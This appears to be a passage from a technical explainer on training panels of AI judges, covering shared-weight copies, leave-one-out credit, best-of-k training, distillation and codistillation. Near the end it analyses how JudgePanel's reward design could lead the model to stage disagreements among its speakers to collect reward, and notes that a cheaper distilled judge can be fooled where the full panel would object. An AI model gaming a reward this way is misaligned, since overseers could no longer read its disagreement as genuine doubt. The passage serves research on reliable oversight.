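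Some remedies for these effects follow from the formulas. Rewarding each judge for its own accuracy, unweighted, removes the weights from training and leaves them to affect only the verdict. If the trainer prefers leave-one-out credit, dividing each judge's credit by its weight roughly evens out the learning speeds. This works better than rescaling a shared reward, because leave-one-out credit has already removed much of the other judges' noise. The operator can also train with equal weights and fit the final ones afterwards, since training changes the judges' error rates. The fitting should use fresh cases, because the judges may look more accurate on the cases they trained on.

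## What changes when the judges are copies of one model or learn from the panel by distillation?

Many panels are one model sampled several times, perhaps with different instructions each time. Training on any judge's credit then changes the parameters they all share, so a trainer can't improve one judge without affecting the others. Distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the outputs of other models, can replace the whole panel with one judge.

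### Shared weights and specialisation

When the judges share their parameters, the policy-gradient update is a sum over all of them:

Σᵢ creditᵢ × ∇ log π(reportᵢ | case, instructionsᵢ)

Suppose the five judges of the running example are copies with identical instructions, and the trainer scores the share of "flawed" votes in case 1. Each of the three "flawed" votes receives +0.09 and each of the two "sound" votes receives −0.0975. The update depends only on the totals, +0.27 for "flawed" and −0.195 for "sound", so giving the whole 0.27 to A and nothing to B or C would have the same effect. If the judges reason in writing before they vote, the update also depends on which text gets the credit, but it still changes all five copies in the same way.

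Copies with identical instructions therefore can't divide the work. Suppose an answer contains either a false claim or an arithmetic error, with equal probability, and each of two judges has time to check for only one. If both always check the arithmetic, they catch the flaw half the time. Training can teach the shared model to choose at random, which raises this to 75 percent. To reach 100 percent, one judge has to check the claims and the other the arithmetic, which requires some difference between them, such as different instructions or a small set of added parameters for each judge.

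Copies also share their blind spots, so sampling more of them removes the randomness of individual votes but doesn't add a second opinion.

### Two quantities called "leave-one-out"

In work on training single models, "leave-one-out" means something different from the credit in the earlier sections. In RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the model answers the same prompt several times, and the trainer reduces each answer's reward by the average reward of the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the average gradient unchanged. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that RLOO consistently outperformed PPO, the more complicated standard algorithm, at training language models on human preferences.

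RLOO compares a sample's reward with those of its siblings, whereas leave-one-out credit compares the panel's score with and without the sample. The table shows both measures for three copies that vote on the same case. A correct vote has a reward of 1, a tied majority vote scores 0.5, and "best of three" scores 1 if at least one vote is correct.

| Votes | Sample | RLOO | Leave-one-out, majority vote | Leave-one-out, best of three |
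|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, one wrong | Each right vote | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Two right, one wrong | The wrong vote | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| One right, two wrong | The right vote | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| One right, two wrong | Each wrong vote | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

RLOO is an accuracy reward with a good baseline, so it trains each sample to be right by itself. The rewards in the other two columns train the model for the group's result. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) show that the two quantities are the same, up to a factor of 1/k for k samples, when the group's result is the average of the individual rewards.

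### Training one model for the result of several samples

Tang and colleagues consider any score f that depends jointly on k samples. Each sample receives leave-one-out credit, and the trainer adds up the k gradients. Under majority voting, the credit is zero unless the winning answer leads by exactly one vote. Under best-of-k, only the best sample receives credit, equal to its margin over the second best. If rewards are 0 or 1, that credit is nonzero only when exactly one sample succeeds, which happens most often when the model solves the problem about once in k attempts.

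To reduce noise further, they also try subtracting the average credit of the k samples from each one. This changes the goal because the average includes the sample's own credit, and they prove that the model then learns to do well in groups of k − 1. With three copies and a majority vote, the objective becomes a plain accuracy reward again. In the first pattern in the table, for example, the credits of +0.5, +0.5 and 0 become +0.17, +0.17 and −0.33, one third of the values in the RLOO column. With five copies, the same step trains for a panel of four, which is as accurate as a panel of three if ties are broken at random.

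This could easily happen by accident, since GRPO subtracts the group's average by default. It may not be bad, because smaller panels give a denser signal, but the trainer should know which panel they are training for.

The clearest results come from programming. Tang and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 70B for average success and another for the best of eight attempts. On validation problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, the version trained for average success solved 24.6 percent with one attempt and 38.1 percent with a hundred. The version trained for the best of eight solved 21.7 percent with one attempt and 54.9 percent with a hundred. Results for majority voting were less clear. On mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model seemed to do better during training, but a 70-billion-parameter model showed no clear benefit, probably because its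 majority answer was already right about 90 percent of the time.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) makes better use of the samples by drawing more than k of them and averaging over every possible group of k. Eight samples, for example, contain 56 groups of five. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on MATH, a set of competition problems, to maximize the best result from eight attempts. The model solved 48.4 percent of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 44.8 percent for the method of Tang and colleagues and 42.6 percent for ordinary training. With a single attempt, it solved 20.7 percent, slightly below the 22.2 percent from ordinary training.

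A best-of-k objective suits program generation because tests can identify a program that works. A panel that rejects an answer whenever any judge reports a flaw is similar only when the answer is flawed. When the answer is sound, a single false alarm makes the verdict wrong, so the training cases have to include both flawed and sound answers.

For majority votes, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, weight each case by how much the group's chance of success rises with the probability p that one sample is right. For five yes-or-no judges, the weight is

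5 × C(4, 2) × p² × (1 − p)² = 30p²(1 − p)²

This is five times the probability that a judge is pivotal. It is 1.32 at p = 0.7 but only 0.24 at p = 0.9 or p = 0.1, so again, cases that most copies get wrong receive little weight.

Their version for supervised training avoids this by maximising the logarithm of the panel's chance of being right. Relative to ordinary training on the correct answer, a panel of five gives a weight of 2.84 to a case with p = 0.1 and 0.22 to one with p = 0.9. This is attractive for oversight because it focuses training on the cases that fool the panel. But a case with a wrong reference answer looks just like a misleading one and would get the same large weight.

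In experiments with Mistral-7B on MATH, supervised training for a majority vote of 16 raised the accuracy of that vote from 23.6 to 25.9 percent. With reinforcement learning, training for a majority vote of four raised the accuracy of a majority vote of 16 from 19.2 to 23.0 percent. The standard errors are about two percentage points, so these gains are encouraging but not conclusive.

If copies of one model vote yes or no on a single case, the best policy under either objective is to vote correctly every time. Rewarding a correct majority verdict therefore mostly changes which cases training emphasizes, and it can't give the copies different skills.

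### Learning from the panel's averaged report

Distillation starts from a panel that already works. The student, a new judge, reads the same cases and learns to report what the panel would have reported on average. If the panel's mean is p̄ and the student reports q, the usual loss is

L(q) = −p̄ log q − (1 − p̄) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = p̄. In the running example the target is 0.52. Training on the verdict alone would use a target of 1, exactly as it would if all five judges had reported 0.95. The averaged report, or soft target, tells the student that this case is close.

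Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argue that soft targets carry much more information per case than hard ones and make the gradient vary less between cases. In their example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot, and the student learns from those small probabilities which things are alike. A yes-or-no judge has only one probability to learn from, so it should benefit less than a judge that gives scores from 1 to 10.

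Very confident reports such as 0.99 and 0.999 have almost the same effect on the loss. To adjust for this, Hinton and colleagues divide the logits of both teacher and student by a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 3, the two reports become 0.82 and 0.91, and the difference is easier to learn.

In a test of the method on speech recognition, a single network identified 58.9 percent of short sound segments correctly, and an average of ten networks identified 61.1 percent. A student trained on both the average and the true labels reached 60.8 percent, keeping more than 80 percent of the gain while needing a tenth of the computation to run. Students given only 3 percent of the training data reached 57.0 percent with soft targets and 44.5 percent with hard labels. The soft targets came from a network trained on all the data, so the student was also learning indirectly from the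 other 97 percent.

Like an agreement reward, distillation needs no checked answers. But the panel stays fixed while the student learns, so no feedback loop can make the verdicts collapse. The student still learns the panel's mistakes, unless the trainer adds checked answers to the loss.

### Judges that learn from one another

In codistillation, the judges are both teachers and students. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) train several copies of a network in parallel. Each copy first trains only on the true labels. Later, its loss gains a second term that penalizes differences from the average prediction of the other copies. In the running example, that average would be 0.425 for judge A and 0.6 for judge E.

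With squared errors and equal weights, the update moves each report pᵢ against

(pᵢ − y) + (pᵢ − average of the others) = (pᵢ − y) + n/(n − 1) × (pᵢ − p̄)

This is negative correlation learning with the sign of the penalty reversed, so it pulls the judges together instead of pushing them apart. In case 1, the expression is −1.2 for E, so E's report of 0.2 rises sharply towards the truth. For A it is −0.1 + 0.475 = +0.375, so A's report of 0.9 falls, although it was the most accurate of the five.

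Individual models can gain a lot from codistillation. When Anil and colleagues used it to train two language models on web text, the models reached the best error of ordinary training in half as many steps and almost matched an average of two separately trained models. Most of the benefit disappeared when both models used the same training data, which suggests that each had been gaining information from the other's share. In a separate test on predicting ad clicks, codistillation reduced the average difference between two retrained models' predictions from 0.029 to 0.019. That stability would be useful to an operator who has to retrain a judge.

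Distillation from the panel may improve individual judges but weaken the panel as a whole. Anil and colleagues warned that in larger groups, where every model learns from all the others, the models might become too similar too quickly. *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) later found mixed results with more than two models.

Chen, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Online Knowledge Distillation with Diverse Peers*, measured the effect on panels. One of the methods they tested, deep mutual learning, also trains each network on the true labels and the average of the others. The error rates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, were as follows, with groups of four:

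| Network | Single, independent (%) | Single, mutual learning (%) | Ensemble, independent (%) | Ensemble, mutual learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40-12 | 6.87 | 6.50 | 5.54 | 5.83 |
| ResNet-32 | 6.34 | 6.18 | 5.15 | 6.41 |
| VGG-16 | 6.12 | 5.94 | 5.14 | 4.99 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.46 | 5.68 | 4.39 | 4.82 |
| WRN-20-8 | 5.27 | 5.04 | 4.76 | 5.00 |

Mutual learning improved the single networks in four of five cases but made the ensemble worse in four of five. An operator who measured only the accuracy of individual judges would usually have approved the change.

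Chen and colleagues also studied two related methods in which the networks share their early layers and all learn from one common target. The distance between the members' predictions fell quickly early in training. On a harder image collection, averaging four ResNet-32 members lowered the error from 27.8 to 23.7 percent when they were trained independently, but only from 27.4 to 27.0 percent under one of the common-target methods. The two other kinds of network in this test did not lose the benefit of averaging.

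The remedy is to train each member on a differently weighted average of the group's predictions, and to train a separate student on the members' combined predictions. With ResNet-32, the members' average then had an error of 23.5 percent, slightly lower than with independent training. A panel could copy this design, with diverse judges as teachers and one student for everyday use.

Leaving a judge's own report out of its target probably matters less than the choice of target. In *Multi-Agent Learning with Cooperation-Driven Optimization Dynamics*, Kouakep, Uann and Carletti (2026) trained groups of five small networks on true labels and a group target, with and without the network's own prediction in that target. Accuracy was similar either way, and was clearly worse only when the target came from one randomly chosen member. Their method pulls confident networks less towards the group, which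 gives a judge like A some protection when the majority is wrong. The main comparison was with one larger network, so we can't tell from it whether the five would have done just as well if trained separately.

### JudgePanel: one model writes the whole discussion

A student can also learn from the panel's discussion. For JudgePanel, Qian and colleagues had a panel of large models compare pairs of chatbot responses. The panel members first evaluated each pair separately, then discussed it if they disagreed, and a final judge decided any case they couldn't settle. Of 20,000 cases, Qian and colleagues kept about 8,500 in which the verdict matched the human label, and trained the 14-billion-parameter student on those transcripts. Reinforcement learning followed, with four rewards:

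- **Outcome:** 1 for a correct verdict. A wrong verdict still earns 0.7 if the majority was right just before the final judgment, 0.5 if the first majority was right, and 0.3 if at least one speaker was right at the start.
- **Discussion:** 1 if the speakers agree from the start and are right, or if somebody changes position and the verdict is right. Other discussions earn 0.3, skipping a needed discussion earns 0.2, and a unanimous mistake earns 0.
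- **Efficiency:** 1 for a correct verdict without discussion, 0.8 if the discussion corrected a mistake, and −0.3 if it overturned a correct majority.
- **Format:** a score for including all the required parts.

The training increases the weight of whichever rewards are furthest below their targets.

On RewardBench, a standard test for judges, JudgePanel scored 91.3 percent, compared with 94.5 percent for the real panel, whose models have 260 billion parameters in total. JudgePanel judged 100 cases in 1.5 minutes, about half the time the panel took. Students seem to learn more from the transcripts than from the verdicts. Before reinforcement learning, a student trained on whole transcripts scored 83.8 percent on RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to small errors. Students trained on separate evaluations without discussion scored 78.6 percent, and those trained on labels alone scored 76.3 percent.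 Their scores on RewardBench were much closer, at 89.5, 88.5 and 87.8 percent.

It is less clear that the written discussion works like a real one. On RewardBench, the final verdict was no more likely to be right when a speaker changed position. Qian and colleagues cite the 91.0 percent accuracy in those cases as evidence of real discussion, but the judge was right 91.3 percent of the time overall.

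The rewards may encourage staged disagreement. Suppose the model is 60 percent sure which of two responses is better. If all three speakers back that response at once, the first three rewards add up to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average. If two speakers first back the other response and then let themselves be persuaded, the total is 2.8 when the verdict is correct and 0.5 when it is wrong, which averages 1.88. The actual training rescales and reweights the rewards, so this calculation shows only that the incentive could exist. Without testing, an operator can't assume that the speakers' disagreement measures doubt.

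### When one judge is enough

If a fixed panel is accurate enough and the operator mainly wants a cheaper or faster verdict, the operator can use a single judge distilled from the panel and not have to divide credit. The distilled judge produces only one report to score, so the trainer can refine it with an ordinary accuracy reward wherever checked answers exist. Credit for individual judges would then matter only for improving the teacher panel.

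The student loses the information in the panel's disagreements. The distillation loss is linear in the target, so matching the five reports one by one gives the same average loss as matching their mean. The loss is therefore the same for the running example as for five judges who all report 0.52. As *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) points out, the student can express how uncertain the verdict is, but not how much of that uncertainty comes from disagreement.

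The usual way to separate the two is with entropy, which measures how uncertain a report is. The mean report of 0.52 has an entropy of 0.692, close to the maximum of 0.693. The five reports have an average entropy of 0.556, and the remaining 0.136 measures their disagreement. If all five had reported 0.52, the entropy of the mean would still be 0.692, but the disagreement would be zero. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) notes that the disagreement part is particularly useful for detecting unusual inputs, the cases an operator would most want to send to a human expert.

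*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) offers a partial solution. It trains one student model to predict the spread of the members' reports as well as their mean, so the student could be used to flag cases where the panel would probably have split. This helps only if the panel's members disagree, and the student must still extrapolate to kinds of cases that none of them judged.

Replacing the panel with a single student also means that an answer passes if it fools the student, even if two of the original five judges would have objected. Running the full panel on a random sample of cases would show how often the student's verdict differs from the panel's, and would take much less compute than running the panel on every case.
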